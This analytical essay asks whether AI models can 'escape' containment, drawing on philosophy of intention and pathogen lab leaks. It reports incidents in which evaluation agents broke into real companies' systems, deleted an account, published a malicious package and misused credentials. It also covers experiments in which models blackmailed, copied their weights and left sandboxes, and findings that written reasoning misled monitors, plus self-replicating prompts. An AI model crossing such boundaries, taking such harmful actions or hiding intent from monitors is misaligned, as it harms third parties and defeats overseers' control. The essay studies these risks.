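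3. AI models have neither goals nor beliefs.
4. So an AI model can't escape.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a model can escape has to reject at least one of them.

### What trying requires

In ordinary English, something can escape without trying to, as gas does when it leaks. A sceptic who holds that escape requires trying can reply that the argument was only about the way a prisoner escapes. That conclusion is narrower but still worth arguing about, because most readers picture a prisoner when they see headlines about AI escaping.

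"Try" also has a weaker use. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa reverses, turns a little and drives forward again until it comes free. When its owner says it is trying to get out, they mean only that it keeps changing its movements until it reaches a certain result. This behaviour is goal-directed, but it takes only a bump sensor and a few rules, and people don't assume that the vacuum cleaner has beliefs.

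Agents built on language models are goal-directed at least in the sense that when one route is blocked, they move to another until something works, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If that counts as trying, trying doesn't require beliefs. Otherwise, whether the agents were trying depends on whether models have goals and beliefs of some richer kind.

### Goals, beliefs and role play

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, use what the thing is designed to do, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Only the last is practical against a chess computer. A player who expects the machine to protect its queen will do much better than one who tries to trace the currents in its chips. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour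 reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it does.

On that view, models probably do have goals and beliefs. Someone who assumed that OpenAI's agents "wanted" the scorer's code could have predicted that they would look for it on Hugging Face, and nobody could have predicted that by studying the weights. The usual objection is that this standard is too loose, since even a thermostat would then "believe" that the room is cold. Dennett more or less accepted this, but thought that talk of belief adds nothing to the simpler description of a thermostat. Nobody has a simpler description that works for an agent that writes its own attack code.

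In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticize research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They use Dennett's phrase "intentional stance" to mean people's tendency to see beliefs and desires in anything that behaves a bit like a person, and they think this tendency has misled AI researchers.

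They compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers reported that chimpanzees were making sentences, until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimp, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it, and that one 16-sign "sentence" was only repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the AI studies. In one well-known case, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In other experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals, such as answering as many questions as possible and shutting itself down. If the model wavers, they report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose a control in which a model is told to recommend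 one dessert and then told that another is better. The model would presumably waver then too, but nobody would consider that dangerous.

They think the research so far can't support strong claims either way about whether models have goals, and they say they take the risks seriously. But they offer the sceptic a good argument. A model has no single character and can take on any number of roles, so its behaviour in a made-up scenario may reveal as little about it as a gangster film reveals about the leading actor. Murray Shanahan and two co-authors had proposed something similar in a 2023 article in *Nature*. On their account, when a chatbot writes that it wants to survive, it is playing a character who would say so, and its training text contains plenty of examples of such characters.

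AI companies often write as though there were no doubt that models have intentions. In a study where models blackmailed fictional employees, Anthropic defined the behaviour as cases where models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". Anthropic had deliberately left the models no other way to reach their goals, and Summerfield and colleagues object to this, among other things.

The comparison with an actor holds only as long as the performance has no effects offstage. An actor playing a burglar who mistakes a real house for the set will break a real window. Shanahan and his co-authors warned that a model playing a character bent on survival could likewise do real harm if it had access to tools. Role play counts against the idea that a model carries a settled wish to be free from one conversation to the next, but not against its having goals within a task, which are all an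 agent needs to work at getting past a barrier.

### One act under several descriptions

Even someone with goals and beliefs can cross a boundary without meaning to. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man sawing a plank that belongs to Smith. If he doesn't know whose it is, he intentionally saws the plank but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank, even though both are the same act. Anscombe's test was to ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank. If he can honestly answer "I wasn't aware that I was", the act isn't intentional under that description.

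An agent that logs in to a stranger's server may, with a single command, be looking for a hidden answer, breaking into a computer, attacking a real company and leaving its test environment. It may intend some of these and not others, and it meant to escape only if it intended to leave the test environment. Three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 show how hard that intention can be to establish.

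### Six runs with an open connection

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for anything similar, and stopped all of them the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of the month hadn't noticed the break-ins.

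All six runs took place in test environments built by the security firm Irregular. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden flag. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The incidents involved three models.

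In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was almost identical to the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then found the company's website. It wrote that the website was real, then downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped when the site no longer responded. In all four runs the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

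Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the fictional company's files that told new programmers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public site for software written in Python. No such package existed, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name for the target to install. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, but eventually found a free email provider that worked. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, exposed its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

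Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine on schedule after 24 hours. The model looked for the target elsewhere, reached the internet, and spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a system it took for part of another contestant's exercise. Then it came across a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds, and stopped.

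In July, Anthropic stated that Claude did not copy itself out or "deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of these cases. The company saw the incidents mainly as an operational failure, in which the models carried out the exercise as instructed under a false assumption about where they were.

Anthropic soon changed part of this account. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as well as poor security. A longer assessment followed in September, after a further search found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke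 into a stranger's machine. Anthropic then conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

If Mythos 5 really believed the internet was a simulation, then by Anscombe's test it didn't intentionally attack anyone real. Nearly every page of its written reasoning suggests that it believed this. Anthropic's researchers tested whether the reasoning could be trusted, mostly by changing something at a chosen point in the run and replaying it from there.

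Separate instances of Mythos 5 were first shown the results of the original commands one at a time, without the rest of the run. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly made that judgment about only 1% or so in the original run. This shows that the evidence was there and that the model could interpret it, but it doesn't prove that the original instance knew the system was real. Summerfield and colleagues make the relevant point about a different study, that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

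A more revealing experiment added evidence that the site was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had accepted the plan because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it more hesitant.

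However, the model wasn't simply indifferent. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet, the model never went on to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped it in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% if the model took three more steps first. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to keep doing what it has been doing.

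The model's answers to questions were not much more reliable. It admitted possible harm in 13% of cases normally and in 27% when the researchers said that nobody would read the answer. Tools for interpreting the model's internal calculations gave some hints that it had doubts it didn't write down, but these tools can produce false results, and Anthropic treats the findings as weak evidence. Similar tools had earlier suggested that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

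Persuasive reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking it. Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. With the model's reasoning removed, leaving only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The replays also make the other two models look different from how they were first described. The research model's decision to stop seemed the most reassuring part of the July report. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so its good behaviour may have been partly luck.

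Opus 4.7's written reasoning matches its behaviour better. The model wrote that the site was real but part of the exercise, so it claimed to believe it had permission. Proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour, as one would expect if it already believed that. A notice that access was forbidden cut its activity against the site from about 69% of replays to 23%, with nearly all of the remaining activity just reading, and a firm note from the operator stopped it completely. So its belief about permission does seem to have guided what it did. The belief was still reckless, since the model almost never asked who had given permission, and when the researchers asked, it conceded every time that nobody had.

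These experiments have their own problems. A Claude model simulated the outside systems in the longer replays, other models graded most of the answers, and every replay began in the middle of a run that was already going wrong. But they are the kind of controlled comparison Summerfield and colleagues had called for, and much better evidence than a quotation from the model's reasoning.

### Four grades of getting out

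The word "escape" can cover at least four relations between an agent and a boundary:

- **Passive outflow.** Something gets out without the model doing anything towards it, as when people leak its weights.
- **Unwitting crossing.** The agent's actions take it past the boundary, but nothing in how it selects them treats the boundary as one.
- **Crossing as a means to a task.** The agent acts on information that something is off limits or blocked, and gets past it because that helps with its job.
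- **Getting out as the aim.** The agent would leave even if that didn't help with anything else.

An agent that gets out to finish a task can act the same as one that wants to be outside for its own sake. The difference should appear once the task no longer requires being outside. Anthropic in effect tested this on the research model by replaying the run with an extra instruction that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty. From the point where it found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. An agent that wanted to be on the internet for its own sake would have had no reason to give up.

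| Case | Best-fitting grade | What the assignment rests on |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's weights, 2023 | Passive outflow | People posted the link, and the model did nothing |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Unwitting crossing | It tried eight times to quit; 87% of its reasoning passages treated the attacks as part of the exercise |
| Research model | Unwitting crossing, until it saw a company's name | Its long tests of the internet, and its readiness to quit in replays |
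| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unwitting crossing, as far as permission goes | Notices about permission changed its behaviour, and proof that the site was real didn't |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Between unwitting crossing and a means to the task | Its reasoning said "simulation", but stronger evidence of reality didn't slow it down |
| OpenAI's agents, July | A means to the task | They combined flaws to get past the sandbox, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task |
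| Claude Mythos Preview | Getting out as the aim, set by the testers | The instructions |

The classifications of the early Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 are the least certain. Anthropic had not yet examined the January run in the same depth, so its classification depends almost entirely on what the model wrote and on its attempts to quit. Mythos 5 resembles a person who avoids looking at the name on the plank. People don't usually accept "I wasn't aware" as an excuse in such a case, but they don't quite call it deliberate theft either.

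Mythos Preview tried to get out only because the testers had made that its task, as Futurism also reported. No known incident outside a staged test shows an agent leaving because it wanted to be elsewhere. The closest candidates are experiments like those in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own weights, or the one described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. In that test, the scenario led Claude Opus 4 to conclude that someone had already copied it to an outside machine, and it made backups without being told to. All the objections about role play apply to these experiments.

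An agent that crosses a containment boundary only as a means to another goal can still do harm. The worst damage of the summer came from agents that were trying to pass a test. AI researchers have long pointed out that more access and resources are useful for almost any task, so even an agent with no wish for freedom may often have reason to get out.

### The Siren study

In November 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a study designed to measure how often its models leave a sandbox when they can. The study uses routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help complete the task.

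Anthropic built 26 sandboxes, from light restrictions on a shared machine to full virtual machines. Each had an easily found configuration mistake or publicly known flaw, so that the test would measure a model's tendency to leave more than its ability to. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the tasks were ordinary system maintenance, and some were impossible to finish from inside. The bait was an important file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service. Extra text urged the model to search thoroughly or stressed urgency, but never gave permission to leave. The whole arrangement sat inside a second, properly sealed sandbox.

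The researchers tested six models in more than 1,700 scenarios, without the safeguards of Anthropic's commercial products. They counted how often a model looked or tried to look outside, how often it used what it found there, and how often it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. They call the last of these misaligned use.

The four most recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or tried to look outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic says training that discourages crossing boundaries explains only part of the improvement.

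The agents may often have looked outside the sandbox almost without realizing it. An agent that has to find a missing file may search every folder it can open, including some that belong to the machine outside. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, a Japanese summary of the study, reports that phrases telling the model to search more widely may have prompted some of the crossings. Misuse is more likely to involve an agent crossing the boundary in order to complete its task. In the typical case described in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it because it believes its task allows this, so even then it may not think it is breaking a rule.

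When the researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions, the models went outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often. The rules included a ban on using credentials unrelated to the task and an instruction to stop and report if something was missing. With the rules, recent models went outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, except Mythos 5, which still did so in nearly a quarter. A tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, used without the rules, lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. When the rules, the reporting tools and a filter that checks each command before it runs were combined, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

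Rules alone wouldn't do much to deter a model intent on escaping, so their effect suggests that most crossings by the recent models came from an unclear boundary, or from giving the task more weight than the boundary, and few if any from a wish to leave. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that wanted to leave might also behave well while it thought someone was watching.

The models often suspected a test. The four recent ones mentioned the possibility in their reasoning in 43 to 67% of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29 and 36%. The models that suspected a test most often also committed the least misuse, and Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made them careful or whether both came from the same training. In the September assessment, however, newer models took severely harmful actions in a simulated exercise only after stating that the environment was fake. A Russian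 report, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), also cites O'Rahilly as saying that Claude may follow the rules better when it believes a situation is real.

In Siren, something outside the sandbox always helps with the task, so the results don't distinguish an agent that leaves to complete the task from one that would have left anyway. A sandbox that is easy to leave but has nothing useful outside it would be a better test of that difference.

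### Which number is the escape rate

Journalists who wanted to report how often Claude escaped had several figures to choose from, and they made different choices.

Faisal (2026) used the figure for looking outside the sandbox, so the summary of *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* states that newer models "escape weakened sandboxes in 21–32% of scenarios". Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* used the figure for misuse and reported in Italian that the newest models leave the sandbox 0.6 to 1.6% of the time. The Russian report gave the same 0.6 to 1.6% as the rate at which models *tried* to get out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reported that the two older models "went rogue" in 12.7% and 25.8% of cases, below a quotation from Anthropic's announcement that gave the 21 to 32% figure for the recent models.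 A reader who compared those numbers would conclude that the newer models were worse.

At least one reporter, 杨 (2026), warned Chinese readers in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that 0.6 to 1.6% was the rate of the more serious misuse, not of attempts to cross the boundary.

If a sandbox escape is a gain in access, the figure for looking outside is the better estimate of how often escapes happen, though it is somewhat too high because it includes failed attempts. The misuse figure is much too low, since an agent that reads a forbidden file has gained access even if it does nothing with what it read. The misuse figure is perhaps the better guide to how much a given model should worry its users.

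These figures can change from one test to another, even for the same model. In the simulated sandbox tests that Anthropic reported in September, Mythos 5.1 made no concrete attempt to cross the boundary in any run. Two months later, in Siren, it misused what lay outside the boundary in about one scenario in eight. Infobae also reports Anthropic's caution that Siren's rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use, because every scenario contains a hole in the containment and a temptation.

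### Which uses of the word need intention

Weights and data can escape without any intention or goal-directed behaviour. "The agent escaped its sandbox" means that the agent ended up reaching beyond the sandbox, which is true even if it went through an open connection believing it was still inside. The sceptic's argument doesn't apply to any of these uses.

"Broke out" and "found a way out" apply only to goal-directed behaviour, because they imply that the agent met an obstacle and kept changing its approach until it got past. They fit OpenAI's agents in July but not Claude's incidents, in which there was no barrier to break through. CPO Magazine's *Claude’s Great Escape* nevertheless described Anthropic's models in its headline as "Hacking Their Way Out of Sandboxes". The models did hack into other organisations, but only once they were online.

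"Tried to escape", "escape attempt" and "deliberately escaped" also require that leaving be one of the things the agent means to do. On Dennett's view, an agent meets this condition if treating it as wanting to get past the barrier predicts what it does next, including what it does when the barrier changes. By that standard, some of OpenAI's agents did try to escape, and Anthropic's statement that Claude made no deliberate attempt is probably right for Opus 4.7 and doubtful for Mythos 5. Someone who thinks intention requires consciousness can accept that the agents got out but will deny that any present model tried to, and no experiment described here could change their mind.

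Saying that an agent "wanted to be free" is an even stronger claim. It would need evidence that an agent leaves containment when doing so wouldn't help with its task, and there is no such evidence from outside staged experiments.

Intention also doesn't show whether an escape took place. The AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 122 test runs, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. One agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a person into approving it. That was about as purposeful as anything Claude did in the July incidents, but it wasn't a sandbox escape, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

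## Whether escape requires life: the comparison with pathogens

Two laboratory accidents show that whether something has escaped depends little on whether it is alive. Some people who accept that escape doesn't require intention still think it requires life, and so think an AI model can't escape. They may feel that a germ that gets out of a laboratory has escaped in a sense worth worrying about because it can multiply, whereas a gas that leaks from a pipe soon disperses.

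### Barriers around a germ

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1, for organisms that rarely make healthy people ill, requires little more than safe work habits and a sink for handwashing. Level 4, for organisms such as the Ebola virus, requires sealed suits or cabinets, airlocks and filtered air. Staff choose the level based on what biologists already know about the organism, such as how it spreads and whether a treatment exists.

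The barriers come in layers. A cabinet encloses the work, the room around it has lower air pressure than the corridor so that air flows in through any gap, and filters and waste treatment clean what leaves the building. But air, water, rubbish and people all have to leave. *Economic Assessment of FMDv Releases*, a study of possible accidents at an American animal-disease laboratory, lists the escape routes as drains, solid waste such as carcasses, the air system, and clothing or insects. According to the study, the risk cannot be eliminated. At an older laboratory on Plum Island, New York, foot-and-mouth virus got past a leaking door gasket in 1971 but stayed on the site. In 1980, a worker probably carried the virus to some cattle there.

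OpenAI's package service posed the same kind of problem, since it was a way out that the work required.

### The missing filter at Sverdlovsk

In spring 1979, staff at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk took a clogged filter out of an exhaust vent and didn't replace it. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the machines ran as usual for several hours, and anthrax drifted to a ceramics factory and a town nearby. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the release to a misunderstanding about a filter that staff had removed for cleaning.

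The plant may have released only a few milligrams of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which uses the accident to test a warning system, gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths in 43 days. Witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

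The bacterium that causes anthrax is alive, but it left the vent as spores, a dormant form that *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* describes as able to survive for decades. The spores did nothing to get out, and the wind carried them as it would have carried soot. Being alive made a difference only after people breathed them in and the bacteria began to multiply. The disease hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the outbreak subsided without a chain of infection.

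### The drains at Pirbright

The Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial had laboratories on the same site at Pirbright in Surrey. Both worked with the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle, sheep and pigs. In the summer of 2007 some of the virus escaped, probably through leaking drains. Government investigators thought that construction vehicles then carried contaminated mud off the site. On 3 August, vets took samples from sick cattle in a field 4.4 kilometres away.

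Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues (2008), in *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007*, used the virus's genome to trace its spread. Many of them worked at the institute, one of the two suspected laboratories, and their results don't show which laboratory was responsible. Both laboratories used a strain from a Welsh border farm in 1967, and within a day one gene of the virus had been found to be 99.84% identical to the same gene in that strain.

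The authorities slaughtered the cattle on the affected farms and found no more cases within 10 kilometres. Then, on 12 September, the disease appeared on a farm outside that zone. To find out whether the site had leaked a second time, Cottam and colleagues compared whole genomes:

1. The September virus shared five small changes with the August viruses that the laboratory viruses they examined didn't have. It had almost certainly descended from the August outbreak.
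2. It differed from the virus on the first farm by nine changes. In an earlier outbreak, the average for one farm infecting the next had been 4.5.
3. There were therefore probably infected farms in between that nobody had found.

Vets tested the sheep in the area and found a farm where the disease had been present for two to five weeks. The outbreaks infected eight premises in total and cost more than £100 million.

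Cottam and colleagues write of a possible "second escape of virus" from the site without asking whether a virus is alive, a question on which biologists disagree. A virus is genetic material in a protein coat. It does not feed, and it relies on a cell to copy it. The vets in Surrey did not need to know whether the virus was alive to work out whether it had escaped, because escape does not depend on being alive.

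A defender of the life requirement could reply that a virus is close enough to being alive, since it multiplies and evolves. I think a defender who says this has given up the requirement, or at least replaced it with a better one. The test would then be whether something multiplies and changes, and software can do that too.

### Computer viruses and the definition of life

NASA has long used a definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The word "chemical" rules out software, so the definition doesn't help much in comparing software with germs.

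In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, used a broader list of nine properties. He uses "computer virus" to mean code that inserts copies of itself into other programs.

| Property of living things | Whether computer viruses have it, according to Spafford |
|---|---|
| Being a pattern, whatever the material | Nearly |
| Reproducing | Apparently, but the computer does the copying |
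| Storing a description of itself | Yes |
| Turning matter or energy to its own use | No, the computer would use the same energy running a game |
| Interacting with its surroundings | Yes |
| Having parts that depend on each other | Yes, but they work again after someone separates and reassembles them |
| Staying stable when conditions change | Yes |
| Evolving | No, programmers make the changes |
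| Growing or expanding | Yes, the number of infected systems roughly doubled each year |

He concluded that computer viruses aren't alive. He compared a computer virus to a photocopier's blueprint, which doesn't reproduce itself just because someone can build the machine from it and use the machine to copy it. It's a good comparison, though a biological virus also depends on something else to do the copying.

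The results for language models are much the same. Their weights are a stored pattern, but computers do the copying and use the electricity. The row on evolution needs a small update, because the agent in Irregular's experiment changed its own model's weights without anyone telling it to. That falls far short of evolution, which requires many generations of copies that inherit their differences.

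Spafford didn't think computer viruses were alive, but he warned that they "cannot be recalled or controlled". He thought the existing ones would keep spreading for years even if people stopped writing new ones immediately. He compared experimenting with them to experimenting with smallpox or anthrax.

### Tierra and the Morris worm

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to create software that was alive. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) counts a system as living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning it can develop features its creator neither designed nor foresaw. He thought computer viruses and worms failed this test because they copied themselves but, "fortunately", didn't evolve.

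His system, Tierra, started with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and occasional errors changed some of them. Those that copied themselves more successfully became more common. Parasites soon appeared, though Ray hadn't designed any.

Ray first planned to run Tierra on an isolated computer labelled "containment facility", but he ended up using a virtual computer with its own machine language. His most urgent reason was that programs evolving in a real machine language might turn into viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. He also wanted to be able to move Tierra to newer machines, and real machine languages were poorly suited to evolution because almost any random change breaks a program.

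In a later summary, Ray wrote that the programs "can not escape", because they run only on the virtual computer. If someone had emailed a Tierra program to a friend, it would have done nothing unless the friend had Tierra too. The virtual computer is therefore a stronger barrier than an ordinary sandbox, whose contents will usually run just as well outside it.

Tierra's programs were therefore alive, or nearly so, by Ray's definition, but they couldn't get out. An earlier program that didn't meet that definition had spread far beyond its author's control.

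On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet. A worm copies itself from one computer to another without needing to insert itself into other programs. Morris included a check to stop several copies from running on the same machine. But an administrator could have fooled it by faking the signal that a copy was already there, so Morris made the worm ignore the signal one time in seven.

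That turned out to be far too often. Copies piled up until the machines could do little but run them, and Spafford writes that the worm "spread out of control". A common estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. A friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping it, but the network was so disrupted that they reached few people in time.

By the working definition, this wasn't strictly an escape, because Morris released the worm himself. But he had meant to limit how many copies would run, and after the release he had no way to enforce the limit.

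### What makes an escape hard to undo

A pathogen's escape can be serious because the pathogen may multiply, last a long time, change as it spreads, and be impossible to recall. None of these properties requires life, and an escape can be terrible even when some of them are missing, as it was at Sverdlovsk, where the anthrax hardly spread from person to person.

| What got out | Multiplies | Lasts | Changes | Its keeper can recall it |
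|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, 1979 | Inside victims, rarely between them | Decades, as spores | Slowly | No |
| Foot-and-mouth virus, 2007 | From farm to farm | Weeks or longer outside an animal | Within weeks | No, but slaughter ended the outbreak |
| Morris worm, 1988 | From computer to computer | Until administrators cleaned and repaired the machines | No | No |
| A model's weights | If someone, or an agent, copies them | As long as anyone keeps a copy | If someone, or an agent, retrains them | No |
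| A self-replicating prompt | When models read it and pass it on | As long as the text remains somewhere | If a model rewords it | Only by finding every copy |

An agent that has only gained reach may have none of these properties, because its developer can switch it off. But what it leaves behind can last, such as the signing key that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory in July.

A self-replicating prompt is text whose instructions lead a model to repeat it in its own output. If an email assistant reads such a prompt and copies it into an email it sends, the recipient's assistant may do the same. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in a test environment with a worm they called Morris II.

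In such an outbreak, each company's model weights stay on its own servers, and the assistants may even run on different models. The text is more like a biological virus than a model's weights are, in that it does nothing until a model reads it and copies it. Switching off one model would protect that model's users but leave the text in everyone else's mailboxes. Reporting such a case as an AI escaping would be misleading, because only the text has spread.

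### When a population of copies grows

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes on average. If the answer is less than one, the outbreak dies out, and if it is more than one, the outbreak grows. The same reasoning works for copies of a model that have to pay their own way:

new copies per copy = (days running × daily surplus) ÷ cost of starting a copy

The daily surplus is what a copy earns each day after paying for its hardware. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a copy has a surplus of $20 a day and that starting another copy costs $500.

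- If each copy runs for 20 days before someone shuts it down, it saves $400, enough for 0.8 of a new copy on average. A hundred copies lead to 80, then 64, and after ten generations about 11 are left.
- If each copy runs for 40 days, it saves $800, enough for 1.6 new copies. After ten generations, a hundred copies have become about 11,000.

The break-even point is 25 days, so a few extra days before anyone notices can decide whether the population grows or dies out. Even a population that is dying out can be a nuisance. In the first case, about 500 copies would run in all before the last one stopped.

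Defenders can change any of the three numbers. They can find copies sooner, as vets did with infected farms, or make it harder for copies to earn money or rent new machines. If the surplus in the second case fell from $20 to $10, each copy would produce 0.8 new ones and the population would shrink.

To earn a surplus of $20, a copy would first have to cover the rent on two accelerators, which cost about $120 to $190 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. The formula also assumes that there is always more paid work and hardware, which can't stay true for long in a growing population.

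METR analysed this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". In a later scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, self-replicating AIs appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open model, and grow to about 100,000 running instances by November. Of these, 70% are trying to earn money and 3% aim to cause destruction. Even starting from 100 instances, their number would have to double about every two weeks. In the 40-day example, doubling would take about two months if each copy started new ones only at the end of its run. By early October 2026, nobody had publicly reported a population of this kind.

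Anthropic's recent tests on smart-home devices bear on the formula, because a copy running on someone else's TV box doesn't need a rented server. Money might then hardly matter, and the important number would be how many further devices each copy takes over before the device's owner unplugs it or installs an update. This is closer to an ordinary epidemic, but the researchers haven't measured that number outside a laboratory.

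### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels, "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. It required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model showed certain dangerous abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development if it couldn't do so in time.

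Like biosafety levels, the levels had layers. The level 3 plans on Anthropic's website (2026) include controls on who may use a model, filters that check questions and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for dealing with tricks that got past the other layers. These layers are meant to stop people from misusing the model, while separate measures protect the weights.

Anthropic's policy at first listed the ability to replicate, which makes models most like germs, among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic changed it to a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, because it had concluded that replication at the level it originally had in mind didn't require level 3 safeguards.

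The same revision narrowed the term "AI Safety Level", which had covered both models and safeguards, to cover only safeguards. This brought it closer to the usage in biology, where a biosafety level describes the laboratory and a separate "risk group" describes the organism.

Deciding which level a model needed was harder, because a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, while a biologist can look up most organisms before opening the vial. At a 2023 summit, Anthropic compared this to a new car that might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power. By the time it published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic had found that models could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to show that they had crossed it. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but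 passing didn't prove that the risk was high.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps AI Safety Levels only as names for the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its level 3 protections, which it has used since May 2025. For more capable future models, it has dropped lists of required controls as "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors and can't yet make that argument.

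### Where the comparison fails

- Germs don't study their containment. A population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but no bacterium looks for a missing filter. OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in Artifactory and told each other what they found. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", which no virus can do.
- Large models need scarce hardware. The virus from Pirbright found suitable hosts in the nearest field, but a very large model can run only where there are enough accelerators, and whoever owns them can switch them off. This matters less for small models.
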